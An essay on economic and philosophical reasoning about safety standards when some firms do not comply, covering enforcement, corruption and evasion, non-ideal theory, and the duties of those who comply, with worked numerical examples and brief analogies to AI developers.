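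A fine may work differently in practice from how the law describes it. A fixed fine may still be graduated in effect, because inspectors are probably more likely to detect a large violation than a small one (Keeler 1990, *Marketable Pollution Permits with Incomplete Enforcement*, citing Jones's article). A graduated fine stops rising once it reaches a legal maximum or everything the firm owns. Bad publicity can also be the same for large and small violations. If a newspaper lists the companies that broke a safety pledge without saying how badly each broke it, a listed company has little reason to do better until it can get off the list.

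Firms can also spend money on fighting a penalty. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, describes a model by Kambhu in which violators hire lawyers to reduce the share of a graduated fine they pay. A stricter standard makes the fine larger, so lawyers become a better investment. But once the lawyers have cut the share a firm pays, each further unit of shortfall costs it less, and it makes less effort to be safe. In Kambhu's model, relaxing the standard always improves violators' conduct. Heyes points out that such a clear result depends on the model's assumptions, but the same mechanism could reduce Jones's gain wherever firms can contest their fines. This is a real possibility in the United States, where William Reilly, as head of the Environmental Protection Agency, said that four out of five of his decisions were challenged in court.

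Arguedas examines what a regulator should do if it can set the penalty as well as the standard. When someone else has fixed the fines and the best available policy tolerates breaches, the regulator may want an extremely strict limit that nobody meets, because the same pollution then counts as a worse breach and draws a higher fine, which lets the regulator spend less on inspections. If the regulator can also choose the fine, it can always replace such a policy with a milder limit that the firm obeys, and get the same level of pollution at a lower cost. Her model has only one firm, so it leaves out the differences in cost between firms that explain the examples above. Still, her result is a good reason to try to change the penalty before settling for a standard that everyone breaks.

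### Income and corruption

A regulator that ignores the cost of inspections will set too strict a target. Heyes cites a study of oil spills in American waters which estimated that preventing one more gallon from spilling cost $5.50 in 1986 dollars. Shipping companies spent $3.98 of that on extra precautions, and the other $1.52, more than a quarter of the total, paid for additional Coast Guard patrols.

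Immordino and Pagano (2003), in *Legal Standards, Enforcement and Corruption*, build a model around this cost. A government sets a minimum standard and decides how much to spend on inspections. A stricter standard tempts more firms to cheat, and because the government can't fine firms more than they are able to pay, it has to inspect more. A government that cares about its citizens will choose a lower standard than it would if enforcement were free. In a country too poor to pay for the inspections that this standard needs, the best standard is lower still, and it rises with national income. If the country can't afford even to set up an inspectorate, it is better off with no standard.

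Corruption makes every inspection less effective. In the model, an official can threaten to report a firm whether or not it has broken the rule. A guilty firm will pay up to the full fine to avoid this. An innocent firm will pay something too, because courts make mistakes and lawyers are expensive. Suppose the fine is 100 and officials inspect half of all firms. If the officials are honest, a violator expects to lose 50 and a complier nothing, so firms will follow any rule that costs them less than 50. Now suppose corrupt officials can extract 100 from a guilty firm and 40 from an innocent one. A violator still expects to lose 50, but a complier now expects to lose 20. Complying saves a firm only 30, so firms will break any rule that costs more than that.

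The government could restore the old incentive by inspecting five firms in six instead of one in two. But inspections cost money, and the extra ones would raise a complying firm's expected bribes from 20 to about 33. Firms would have to pass this increase on to customers, who might stop buying. Immordino and Pagano therefore conclude that the best standard falls as corruption rises.

They also consider a government that wants bribes for itself. In the model, such a government sets a stricter standard as corruption rises, but only while corruption is modest. When officials already take a great deal in bribes, a strict standard would drive firms out of business, so the government relaxes the rules to keep them in business. This only partly supports what economists call the tollbooth view, which holds that such a government writes strict rules in order to sell exemptions from them, and so predicts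 that the most corrupt countries have the strictest rules.

To test the model, Immordino and Pagano compared environmental rules in 70 countries using a survey-based index. Richer countries had stricter rules, and more corrupt countries had milder ones. Strict rules also create opportunities for bribery, so causation could run in either direction. To address this, they repeated the analysis using only the differences in corruption that schooling, civil rights, latitude and religion could predict. The link with corruption remained, but the link with income was no longer distinguishable from zero.

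These results are weaker support for lowering standards in corrupt countries than they may appear. The survey index covers how consistently governments enforce their rules as well as how strict the rules are, and corruption would lower the enforcement score whatever rules a government chose. Immordino and Pagano also acknowledge that people may want a cleaner environment as they grow richer, and that polluters may find it easier to lobby a corrupt government. Djankov and colleagues found the opposite pattern in business regulation, where more corrupt countries require more procedures to start a company. Immordino and Pagano suggest that treaties and the newness of environmental law have kept environmental regulation closer to the public interest. Most importantly, the data cover only the standards governments chose, not whether a corrupt country with mild rules ends up with cleaner air than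 an equally corrupt country with strict ones.

The model does show why copying a standard from a richer or more honest country is risky. The same standard needs more inspections where officials take bribes, and the country copying it can usually afford fewer.

### When one careless party is enough

The calculations so far add up the safety of many firms, so a very careful firm can make up for a careless one. This is reasonable for ordinary pollution but wrong for a disaster that any single party could inflict on everyone.

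Suppose five laboratories work with a virus capable of causing a pandemic. Four follow a strict safety rule, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of letting the virus escape. The fifth ignores the rule and has a 5 percent chance. If an escape at one laboratory doesn't change the chance of an escape at another, the chance that all five get through the year safely is 94.6 percent (0.999⁴ × 0.95), which leaves a 5.4 percent chance of at least one escape. Even if the four compliant laboratories became perfectly safe, the risk would still be 5 percent.

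Suppose the fifth laboratory accepts a weaker rule. That laboratory's risk falls to 2 percent, while the other four relax a little and their risk rises to 0.5 percent each. Those four are five times as dangerous as before, but the total risk has dropped to 3.9 percent.

This gain is easy to lose. If the four careful laboratories slip to 1 percent each, the total is 5.9 percent, which is worse than under the strict rule. The break-even point is about 0.87 percent each. If the four relax to 0.5 percent and the fifth laboratory ignores the weaker rule too, the total rises to 6.9 percent. Before weakening the rule, a regulator would want good evidence that the fifth laboratory will comply, and some way to stop the others from relaxing. If the weaker rule is only a minimum and the four keep their old practices, the total falls to 2.4 percent.

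The assumption of independence matters too. Suppose most escapes have a shared cause, such as a faulty filter that all five laboratories bought from the same supplier. Escapes would then tend to happen together, and in the extreme case the total risk would equal that of the most dangerous laboratory, which is 5 percent under the strict rule and 2 percent under the weak one, even if the risk at each of the other four rose to 1 percent. At the other extreme, if no two laboratories could ever have an escape in the same year, the risks would add up to 5.4 percent under the strict rule and 4.0 percent under the weak one, or 6.0 percent under the weak one if the other four rose to 1 percent. So the weak rule is safer in every case if the careful laboratories stay at 0.5 percent, but if they rise to 1 percent, which rule is safer depends on how closely the risks are linked.

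Nobody could measure these risks directly. A laboratory with a 0.1 percent annual risk would have one escape in a thousand years on average, so a decade without accidents barely helps distinguish a true risk of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent. A regulator has to estimate the risk from the precautions it can see, and the difference between 3.9 and 5.4 percent may be smaller than the error in its estimates. A large difference between the holdout and everyone else is easier to establish, and is usually enough to decide where the next inspection or grant should go.

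For risks of this kind, the last column of the table matters more than total safety. Under the flat penalty, raising the standard from 0.5 to 1 lowers the worst firm's safety from 0.5 to 0. Under the graduated penalty, the worst firm's safety stays at 0.25 whichever standard the regulator picks, so the gain that Jones identified does not make the weakest point any safer. Raising the graduated penalty from 0.5 to 1 per unit of shortfall would increase the worst firm's safety to 0.5. AI developers are in a similar position to the laboratories if a single company's model could cause harm everywhere, because further precautions at the most careful companies would then do little to reduce the danger from the least careful one.

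### Where the risk goes

A strict standard may also move a dangerous activity to places where the standard has less force or where inspectors don't see it. It may lead a government to set up an inspectorate that does little inspecting. These effects may not appear in the official compliance figures.

The simplest way to escape a rule is to work somewhere else. In the invented region, the orders went to plants across the road, but they could as easily have gone across a border, as some of AI companies' work can. Relocation is hard to measure, however. Cohen notes that a firm planning a new plant will probably look for a place that tolerates pollution, and that people who mind pollution less are more likely to settle near a polluting plant. If a polluting plant is in a tolerant town, the firm may therefore have moved it there to avoid strict rules elsewhere, or the tolerant residents may have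 arrived after it.

The laxer place can even be another company under the same owner. Heyes describes how large American corporations put their most environmentally risky activities into subsidiaries with few assets. If there is an accident, the subsidiary cannot pay a large fine or much compensation, and the parent's wealth is out of reach. Ringleb and Wiggins found evidence in 1992 that this practice was significant in the United States. The law is equally strict for both companies, but a penalty that would deter the parent has little effect on a subsidiary with few assets. Raising the penalty only makes the arrangement more attractive. A regulator could respond by requiring anyone who runs a dangerous activity to carry insurance or post a bond, so that every operator has some money to lose.

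Other firms stay where they are and hide their violations. Cohen cites an estimate by Sigman that banning the legal disposal of used motor oil, and requiring people to reuse or recycle it instead, would significantly increase illegal dumping. Dumped oil is more hazardous than oil disposed of in the old legal way, so the ban could harm the environment. The logic is the same as for the flat penalty. Some people who would have paid a modest price for legal disposal will not pay the higher price of recycling, and once they are breaking the law they have no reason to dispose of the oil carefully.

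Heyes reports a model by Nowell and Shogren in which making legal disposal cheaper always reduces illegal dumping, whereas raising the fine may increase it, because firms spend more on contesting the charges. A regulator that wants to ban a moderately dangerous practice should therefore check what people will do instead, and may need to subsidise the safe alternative first.

A firm can also make itself harder to inspect without moving anything, for instance by adding clean but useless sections to a plant so that an inspector who samples a few outlets is less likely to find the illegal one. American inspectors have to start from outside a plant's fence, and Heyes suggests that a firm could buy the surrounding land to keep their instruments at a distance. In his model, more frequent inspections encourage firms to invest in such concealment, while more thorough inspections discourage it. An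 inspectorate with a fixed budget may therefore learn more from a few thorough visits than from many quick ones.

Governments can also hide a failure. Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, who study why reforms fail in developing countries, use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for when a state copies the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere without acquiring their function. The state passes the model law and opens the agency, and foreign donors or treaty partners accept these as progress. With a safety standard, the result is paper compliance, where the country has the required laws, offices and reports but the conduct they were meant to change continues.

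India has a driving test, examiners and a licence, as any road safety standard would require. But Immordino and Pagano cite a study by Bertrand and colleagues which found that officials failed applicants arbitrarily. Applicants often paid bribes to get a licence, and people who could not drive often received one. A harder test would probably not have helped, since officials who ignored skill would have had another excuse to fail people and could have asked for larger bribes.

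Copying can do further damage if the new rules overload an institution that was working. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock call this premature load-bearing. Suppose the region's two inspectors check valves competently every month. The government adopts a foreign standard that also requires them to certify the welds on double-walled tanks, for which they have neither the equipment nor the training. They can't refuse to issue certificates without closing every plant, so they sign whatever the plants send them, and plant owners learn that an inspector's signature means nothing. The paperwork also takes up most of the inspectors' time, so they stop doing the monthly valve checks, which were the only inspections preventing leaks.

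## What non-ideal theory tells a standard-setter to aim at

A government that can predict how many leaks will occur under each rule still has to choose a rule. It may have to decide whether to accept more leaks now for fewer later, and whether to keep aiming at a standard that some plants refuse to meet. Philosophers disagree about both questions, mostly in debates about justice in whole societies, but their positions also imply conflicting advice for the government of the invented region.

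Suppose the government knows that a rule requiring double-walled tanks would send orders to the four plants that ignore it. It has enough inspectors for one new programme at a time, and it has three to choose from:

- Require the tanks now.
- Require hand-operated valves and a weekly check. All ten plants would comply, but only if the government promised not to demand new tanks for 30 years.
- Start with sales records. For ten years, large buyers would record which plant supplied their gas, and the plants would only do the weekly check. The government would then require the tanks and use the records to stop buyers ordering from plants without them, so the four defiant plants would have to install tanks or lose their customers.

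| Programme | Leaks in the first decade | Leaks in each later decade | Total over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Tanks now | 12.6 | 12.6 | 37.8 |
| Valves, with the promise | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Records first, if the plan works | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| Records first, if it fails | 8 | 8 | 24 |

### Keeping the ideal as the target

Rawls thought non-ideal theory needs an ideal to aim at. In *The Law of Peoples* he looks for steps towards it that are morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective. Simmons turned these conditions into three tests in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010). Hendrix explains the tests in *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?* (2010). A policy is permissible if it does not infringe anyone's legitimate moral interests too profoundly, possible if there is some hope of putting it in place under present politics,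 and effective if it is likely to bring society closer to the ideal. Policies should also deal with the more grievous injustices first.

Requiring the tanks now fails the test of effectiveness because it would produce more leaks than doing nothing, even though it most resembles the target of all the programmes.

The valves would immediately halve the number of leaks, but they may fail the same test. Simmons judges a policy as part of a strategy for removing every injustice, so improving something is not enough. The promise that comes with the valves would keep the region at five leaks per decade for 30 years, when one per decade might be achievable. Simmons accepts that a society should sometimes choose a policy that is worse in the short term, because the better one would permanently prevent further progress. A 30-year promise is not permanent, but most of the officials who made it would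 be gone before it ended.

That leaves the sales records, with which there would be three more leaks in the first decade than with the valves. People who live near the plants today would suffer those leaks so that later residents could be safer. It is hard to say whether this is permissible, and Hendrix notes that neither Rawls nor Simmons defines the test very precisely. A government would at least have a better case if it warned and compensated the neighbours.

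Simmons leaves permissibility to philosophers, and possibility and effectiveness to social scientists who know the particular society. Hendrix thinks judging possibility and effectiveness also requires a general account of what stands in the way of reform, and sketches three. In the first, from John Stuart Mill, the obstacle is unexamined customs. In the second, from Marx, it is the way the economy is organised. In the third, from Michel Foucault, it is ideas and institutions that keep each other in place, which also gives theorists a reason to distrust their own judgment.

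The choice between valves and records depends on which account fits the region. If owners keep their old tanks out of habit, one successful demonstration might persuade them, and the 30-year promise would concede far too much. If the four plants refuse to comply because they profit from their rivals' orders, a demonstration will achieve little, but the records would address the cause. If the region's engineers have only worked with single-walled tanks, the government should be wary of their advice that nothing else is practical.

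Rawls also used the ideal to judge which injustices are most urgent, by how far they depart from it. Kugelberg and Stemplowska point out in *Partial Compliance Theory* that he admitted this was extremely rough and relied on intuition. Safety standards have the same difficulty. One plant may have a new tank that nobody checks, while another has an old tank and an excellent maintenance crew. Counting each plant's unmet requirements won't show which tank is more likely to leak.

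### Comparing the available options

In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Amartya Sen argues that people who want to reduce injustice should compare the options they have instead of searching for a target. He thinks a picture of a perfectly just society does not help with this comparison. In one of his analogies, which May repeats, nobody has to identify the world's tallest mountain before comparing the heights of Kanchenjunga and Mont Blanc.

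The ranking does not have to be complete either. *Sen on Justice and Rights* (Kamm 2011) notes that for Sen we can answer some questions about comparative justice without being able to answer them all, and that he favours removing injustices we can recognise over pursuing perfect justice. The region's government could therefore rule out an immediate requirement for the tanks, which is worse than doing nothing, before deciding between valves and records.

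Simmons replies that the option that looks best on its own merits may block further progress. If the government compared the options only over their first decade, it would choose the valves and then be stuck with them. Kugelberg and Stemplowska give an example from education. One reform encourages private schools to share resources with state schools, and another moves money within state schools from buildings to better teachers. Both would help children now. Someone who thinks an ideal system would have no private schools has a reason to prefer the second, because it is more likely to lead there.

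May doubts that this reply defeats Sen, since only a very short-sighted comparison would ignore dead ends. The government can compare whole sequences of events. Over 30 years, the records lead to 10 leaks if the plan works, while the valves lead to 15. Even if the government wants a long-term goal, that goal could be a reasonably good arrangement that allows for human failings. In the region, this might be the tank rule with four plants that never comply but cannot take orders away from their rivals, which would result in 4.6 leaks per decade.

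The comparison still depends on the full-compliance figure of one leak per decade. Kugelberg and Stemplowska use the term "narrow full compliance theory" for working out what one requirement would achieve if everyone followed it. They consider this an essential part of any theory of partial compliance, because people might in fact follow the requirement. They are less convinced of the need for a comprehensive theory, which would describe a society where everyone meets every requirement. This settles most of the dispute for a standard-setter. The government should work out the full-compliance result of each rule it is considering, but it doesn't need agreement on what a perfectly safe region would look like.

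### A near gain or a distant optimum

The records are a better choice than the valves only if the plan works. Gerald Gaus, in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), pictures possible societies as points in a mountain range, with height representing justice. We can judge the height of nearby points fairly well, because those societies resemble our own, but we judge distant ones much less reliably. Sometimes a modest peak is close by, while the highest peak seems to lie far away in another direction. We then have to choose between a fairly certain gain and a larger but doubtful one. Gaus calls this "the Choice". He thinks it is a serious problem for anyone guided by an ideal, since they may ask people to give up real improvements to pursue a peak whose height and position they have misjudged.

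In the region, the decision depends on p, the chance that the plan will work. If it works, there are 8 leaks in the first decade and 1 in each of the next two. If it fails, there are 8 in every decade. The expected total is 8 + 2 × [p + 8(1 − p)], or 24 − 14p. This is lower than the 15 leaks under the valves only if p is more than about 64 percent. At even odds, the government should expect 17 leaks under the plan, so the valves are better.

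The answer changes if the government can fall back on the valves after ten years. A failed plan then leads to 5 leaks in each later decade instead of 8, so the expected total is 18 − 8p, and the records are now better whenever p is above 37.5 percent. A distant target is much less risky if the near gain is still available after a failure.

The government may also be wrong about how much safe tanks would reduce leaks. If they would reduce leaks only to three per decade, the records would need a 75 percent chance of success to be worth choosing, even with the valves to fall back on. The government should be surest of its estimate when it is about to give something up to achieve that reduction.

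### Diagnosing failures and testing remedies

Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, goes further than Gaus and argues that we should stop using political ideals as long-term targets. His argument starts from a society's limited stock of money, technology, institutions and motivation. The society can convert some of these into others, or use them to build up more for later, but whatever it uses for one aim is unavailable for another. For example, the region's two inspectors could train more inspectors, but they would have to skip some visits. A state of affairs is feasible only if the society could reach it from its present stock.

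An ideal may lie beyond this limit. If so, the theorem of the second best gives us a reason to expect that the best state we can reach won't resemble it. We also can't find out whether a distant ideal is feasible, because too many factors interact and early choices close off later ones. Wiens thinks the calculation is beyond human ability, but he is more hopeful about limited reforms over the short to medium term.

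Wiens therefore proposes measuring progress by how far we have moved from known failures. Reformers would look for a situation that is worse than some feasible alternative, diagnose its causes, compare the advantages and drawbacks of possible remedies, and choose one that seems to leave room for further improvement. Wiens concedes that they could still get stuck where every small change makes things worse, even though much better arrangements exist. He attributes this to limited foresight, which affects reformers guided by an ideal just as much.

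Elizabeth Anderson takes a similar approach in *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), a book about racial segregation in the United States. She begins by diagnosing what is wrong and treats ideals as hypotheses about how to fix it that people have to test in practice. She also warns that starting from an ideal can hide the problem. In an ideal society nobody would need to take notice of race, but it does not follow that officials in a segregated society should ignore it.

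The diagnosis for the region is that orders move to the plants with old tanks. The government could test the remedy by asking a few large buyers to keep records for two years while inspectors compared them with actual deliveries. If the records were mostly false, the remedy's chance of success would be well below half, and the government could choose the valves instead with little time lost. It could also test the new tanks by having two plants install them first, to see whether leaks fall by nine tenths or whether crews become careless once they trust the equipment.

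Wiens's doubts about distant targets apply less to most safety standards than to his own examples, which are deep changes to whole societies. He mentions one philosopher who writes of a horizon of 500 years or more. Double-walled tanks, by contrast, already exist, and an official can visit a plant that uses them. The doubts apply more strongly when a standard assumes a technique that nobody has invented, or an honest inspectorate in a country that has never had one.

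### What people ought to do and what they will do

The government has to plan around the four plants' defiance, but on David Estlund's view in *Utopophobia* (2019), that defiance is no argument against the standard. He argues that a requirement of justice can be correct even if we know that nobody will meet it, just as lying would still be wrong if everyone went on lying.

This applies only to those who could comply but are unwilling to, although philosophers disagree about whether inability always excuses. Kugelberg and Stemplowska consider people who could not rid themselves of all their racial biases. On one view, they would have no duty to do so. On another, racism deserves condemnation whether or not people can control it.

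Motives can also limit what is feasible without anyone being at fault. Wiens gives the example of decent people who would cooperate if they could count on others, but who have a lot to lose and no such assurance. He thinks international economic cooperation broke down between the world wars for this reason. A plant owner who would buy safe tanks if the other nine did is in the same position. That owner needs evidence that the others will buy them too, which a fine or a lecture would not provide.

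Estlund does not conclude that we should always act as the ideal requires. He draws on a case that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published in 1986. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book and is the best person to do it. The best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it, although nothing would prevent him, and that would be the worst outcome. If he declines, someone else will write an adequate review.

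Jackson and Pargetter hold that he ought to accept and write the review, and also that he ought not to accept. These claims are consistent because the first is about the whole course of action and the second is about accepting, given that he won't write the review. The opposing view is that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. This has the awkward consequence that he ought to take a step that leads to the worst result, while Jackson and Pargetter's view has the awkward consequence that he escapes a duty through his own laziness.

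Estlund applies the same reasoning to institutions. A society may have a duty to build an institution and comply with it, but it should not build the institution if it will not comply. The region likewise ought to adopt the tank rule and follow it. Since four plants would not follow it, the government should not simply adopt it now.

What a party ought to do is a separate question from what others should plan for. An editor who knows Procrastinate's habits should send the book to someone else, and can still think badly of him. Likewise, the government should plan for four defiant plants, though their owners are still in the wrong. An owner, however, cannot use the same forecast as an excuse. An owner who says "I would never maintain a safe tank, so there is no point in my buying one" is treating their own choice as something outside their control. Such an owner could remove the choice, for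 instance by signing a maintenance contract that is expensive to cancel.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen made a related point about Rawls's view that unequal pay is just if it is necessary to help the worst off. As Kugelberg and Stemplowska summarise his objection, high pay may be necessary from an employer's point of view, because skilled workers refuse to do the job for less. But the workers themselves could accept less, so they can't justify their demand by calling it necessary, any more than a kidnapper can justify a ransom that way. Similarly, the government may have good reason to pay a rich owner to install a safe tank, even though the owner has no good reason to demand the money.

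It is also hard to judge how much non-compliance to expect. Kugelberg and Stemplowska warn that assuming people will never behave better than they do now may concede too much from the start. They add that Rawls asked under what conditions people would sustain full compliance, rather than taking it as given. A forecast that four plants will defy the tank rule holds only while buyers are free to move their orders, and the records are meant to change that.

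### Whether to assume full compliance at all

Even philosophers who accept ideal theory disagree about whether it should assume that everyone complies. Simmons defends the assumption because it makes comparisons fair. If everyone follows the rules, any difference between two societies must come from the rules themselves. If some people break them, the results "depend on more than simply the different ordering effects of the principles", as Simmons puts it in a passage Hendrix quotes. *The Value of Ideal Theory* adds that the assumption helps separate questions about distribution from questions about punishment. An engineer comparing two valves has a similar reason to test both on a bench, because the results of a trial at two badly run plants might only reflect how each plant was run.

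May's defence, which rests on the duties that members of a cooperative scheme owe one another, also covers what should happen when somebody breaks a rule. May's example is the quiet carriage of a train. The basic rule requires silence and assumes that all passengers will comply. It doesn't cover what to do when a passenger makes a phone call, so a complete set of rules needs further ones that do. The passengers may ask the caller to stop, and then fetch the conductor, but presumably they may not throw the phone out of the window.

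One noisy passenger doesn't cancel the rule, but May thinks it lapses if everyone ignores it, and passengers can then no longer demand silence from one another. He gives no threshold for this, and it would vary between schemes. Someone drafting a pact among companies could specify how members will respond to a single breach and how many breaches will release everyone. The pact need not be permanent. In another of May's examples, political parties agree on how to run a country between the fall of a dictator and the first election, and they too need terms that assume everyone will keep them.

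Some defenders of Rawls instead use the full-compliance rule to limit what others may demand of people who comply. On this view, reformers should not take away basic liberties or opportunities that people would have if everyone behaved justly, even when that would make society better overall. Defenders of this view allow exceptions where a small sacrifice would prevent great harm.

In *Constructivism, Strict Compliance, and Realistic Utopianism*, Laurence (2017) objects that Rawls conflated strict compliance with a realistic utopia, the best society we could realistically hope for. Laurence thinks that a realistic utopia is a good basis for ideal theory and that strict compliance is not, so we can keep the distinction between ideal and non-ideal theory without assuming that everyone complies. Alan Hamlin and Zofia Stemplowska have also objected that this assumption leaves out the cost of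 getting people to comply. Similarly, a bench test of valves shows which one is better but leaves out the cost of inspecting them.

In *Nonideal Justice as Nonideal Fairness*, Arvan divides the missing costs into those of injustice and those of reform. His example is the American health care reform of 2010, which required businesses and insurers to pay for the care of people who might have been healthier if the country had always had a just system. These costs wouldn't arise in an ideal society, so principles designed for one don't determine who should pay them.

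Rawls derived his principles from an imagined agreement, the original position, in which people choose rules for their society without knowing their own place in it. Arvan adapts this to unjust conditions. He argues that the people making the agreement would want various legal, social, cultural and economic means of fighting injustice, shared out equitably and inclusively. He intends the method to suit people with very different politics. He notes that even the libertarian Robert Nozick fell back on something like fairness when it was impossible to trace who would have owned what without past injustices.

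For the region's government, this means choosing a programme as if it did not know whether it would be a careful owner, a defiant one, or a present or future neighbour. It might still choose the records, but it would probably compensate people living near the plants during the first decade and lend money to owners who could not afford tanks. The method is good at revealing burdens that a total of leaks leaves out, but less good at settling how much each group should bear. Its results also vary with the background theory, so people with different politics may still disagree after using it. Arvan also accepts that utilitarians may not need the method, since they can weigh the burdens of reform directly.

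In 2020, Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton applied these ideas to algorithmic fairness, the study of how computer systems can treat groups of people unfairly. They argued in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* that many proposed methods compare the world with an ideal in which some statistic is equal across groups, and then try to shrink the difference. They warned that this can neglect the causes of the inequality, who is responsible for correcting it, and the effects of the correction.

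### Where the positions differ and where they agree

The positions give the region's government different answers to at least four questions:

| Question | One answer | A rival answer |
|---|---|---|
| Must it settle on a final standard before choosing a first step? | Yes, or it cannot tell whether the step is progress (Simmons) | No, it can compare the options it has (Sen) or start from known failures (Anderson) |
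| May it allow more leaks now to have fewer later? | Yes, if the step is permissible and likely to lead to the target (Simmons) | Be wary, because the distant gain may be an illusion (Gaus) |
| Does the owners' refusal count against the tank rule? | No, they are simply in the wrong (Estlund) | It can, because limits on motivation are limits on what is feasible (Wiens) |
| Should it work out the rule by assuming that everyone complies? | Yes, because the rules for breaches depend on that rule (May) | No, the best realistic arrangement is a better starting point (Laurence) |

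None of the three accounts supports requiring the tanks now. They all depend on a forecast of how owners and buyers will respond, which the government has to get from evidence, not philosophy. Each also gives the government a reason against the 30-year promise. For Simmons, the promise blocks the way to the target. For Sen, it makes the later decades worse, and for Wiens, it rules out future remedies.

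The government should therefore bargain over the length of the promise before it chooses between valves and records. Suppose the plants would accept the valves in return for a promise of only ten years. The region would have 5 leaks in the first decade and 5 in the second, when it would introduce the sales records. In the third it would have 1 leak if the records worked and 5 if they did not. The expected total is 15 − 4p, where p is the chance that the records work. This is lower than the total under the long promise if the records have any chance of working. It is also lower than the total from starting with the records and keeping the valves in reserve, unless p is above 75 percent.

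## What those who comply owe when others do not

A government can take into account in its plans that some owners will refuse to comply. The owners who do comply still have to decide how much to do, and the government has to decide how much more it may fairly ask of them.

Suppose five companies store gas on an industrial estate beside a town. Without detectors and barriers, leaks are expected to injure 100 residents per decade. Each company agrees to install enough equipment to prevent 20 of these injuries, but two of them then do nothing. The equipment can go anywhere on the estate, so the other three could do the missing work as well as their own. They might each owe only their original share, which would leave 40 expected injuries per decade, or a third of the total, which would prevent all 100. Or the agreement might have lapsed, so that they owe nothing.

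The first units are cheaper to remove than the later ones. If removing x units costs a company $10,000 times x², then removing 20 units costs $4 million and removing 33⅓ costs $11.1 million.

### The case for a fair share and no more

Liam Murphy and David Miller defend versions of what Kugelberg and Stemplowska call the fair share view, on which the three companies owe 20 units each. Murphy holds that everyone in a position to help shares the duty to help others. Each person owes a fair share of what the group owes, and that share does not grow when others default. Miller argues that a company that does nothing remains responsible for its 20 units because it is a moral agent, unlike a tree that falls across a road. He concludes that it would be wrong to make the other companies take on those units.

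Murphy and Miller both allow for emergencies. Murphy thinks his principle may not apply to some special rescues, though it would apply to recurring emergencies. Miller accepts that bystanders can have humanitarian obligations to step in, but denies that these are duties of justice.

Moen (2022), in *Making Sense of Full Compliance*, finds a similar limit in Rawls and thinks it explains why Rawls assumed full compliance. Under that assumption, each person's share is what they would have to contribute to just institutions if everyone else contributed too. People who do more may make their society better, but on this reading they do not make it more just, and nobody can demand that they do more. Rawls also expected a scheme that made such demands to be unstable, because people may stop supporting it once its burdens on them outweigh its benefits to them.

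Murphy's limit covers duties to help but not duties not to harm, which each of us owes whatever others do. If each company's own tanks create 20 units of risk, removing that risk is part of the duty not to harm the neighbours, and a rival's failure does not release anyone from it. Only removing the further 13⅓ units would count as help. If the gas seeped from an abandoned mine under the estate instead, removing any of the 100 units would be help. Most safety standards cover risks that people create themselves, so it is hard to argue that the three companies owe nothing.

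### What the residents are owed

The residents did nothing wrong, but the fair share view allows 40 of them to be injured. Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss a similar case from Peter Singer. Ten children are drowning in a pond, and each of ten adults on the bank could rescue them all. If nine adults walk away, it seems the last should rescue all ten, just as the last should if a fallen tree had kept the others from the water.

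Kugelberg and Stemplowska also argue that Murphy's fixed share is unworkable. If adults arrive at the pond one by one, any moment for counting them and dividing up the children is arbitrary. And if one adult quickly saves all ten children, but other people's actions cannot change anyone's share, each of the other nine adults still has a duty to save a child, although none is left in the water. Anyone who thinks that duty has ended accepts that our duties depend on what others have done. Murphy could divide the remaining work again each time somebody leaves, but on the estate that would give 33⅓ units each, the result he wanted to avoid.

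They reply to Miller that we help the victims of wrongdoers all the time without thinking the wrongdoers any less responsible. They imagine ten people in hospital with rabies. Someone deliberately infected five of them using a sick dog, and the other five caught it from an infected dog by accident. All ten should have an equal chance of treatment.

Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, agrees with Murphy and Miller that it is unfair when some people have to take up the slack, but blames the people who leave it, not the principle that requires others to act. Each idle company wrongs both the residents it fails to protect and the companies that have to work harder. Like Anja Karnein, Finley thinks this unfairness does not reduce what the three companies owe the residents. It does affect what the idle companies should pay in compensation. This seems right where the victims are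 outsiders. The residents have no part in the companies' dispute over who should pay, but they would suffer for it under a strict cap.

Finley's real-world example is the rescue of migrants in the Mediterranean. In 2013 a boat carrying around 500 migrants sank off the Italian island of Lampedusa, and more than 300 people died. Italy's navy then ran a rescue programme that is credited with saving some 200,000 people in a year. Italy argued that it should not have to pay for this alone and asked the rest of the European Union for help. The EU replaced the programme with one that critics said was mainly about border control, and thousands of people a year continued to die or disappear at sea. Finley thinks Italy had a good complaint against the other states, but that this did not justify leaving anyone in the water.

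Each idle company might reply that its own help would have changed little while the other refused. Finley considers a stronger version of this excuse, in which three swimmers can each save two of six drowning children easily, and three at most. One swimmer saves three and the others, Smith and Jones, save none. Jones points out that if she had helped and Smith had not, the first swimmer would still have had to save three. Finley answers that Jones still contributed to the burden, much as each vote for a winning candidate contributes to a victory that no single vote decided. But she is to blame only if she had a fair opportunity to act well. A company that cannot afford the equipment therefore does not treat its neighbours unfairly, even though it leaves them the same 20 units as an unwilling company would.

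### How much more

Finley does not say how much slack people must take up. Act consequentialists, who judge an act only by its results, would have each complying company continue until the next unit would cost more than it is worth. If preventing an injury is worth $600,000, each of the three should stop at 30 units, where the cost of another reaches that figure, leaving 10 of the 100 units in place. If all five companies had complied, the last unit at each would have cost only about $400,000, so removing all 100 would have been worthwhile. The two defaults therefore lower the best total as well as raising each complying company's share.

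There are positions between this and a strict cap. Kugelberg and Stemplowska mention one on which people must do more than their share, but less than if the shortfall were an accident. Michael Ridge would divide the leftover burden between rescuers and victims. Finley objects that the victims had no share of the duty to begin with and do not acquire one when somebody else defaults. In *Studies in Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, Berg (2015) argues that two non-consequentialist theories, intuitionism and Kantianism, can require more of compliers without making extreme demands on them.

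Even if the three companies must remove 30 units each, the 20-unit share still shows how much of the work belonged to someone else. Each of the three spends $9 million instead of $4 million, so together they spend an extra $15 million. The two idle companies saved only $8 million between them, so a fine that took back those savings would cover about half of the extra cost.

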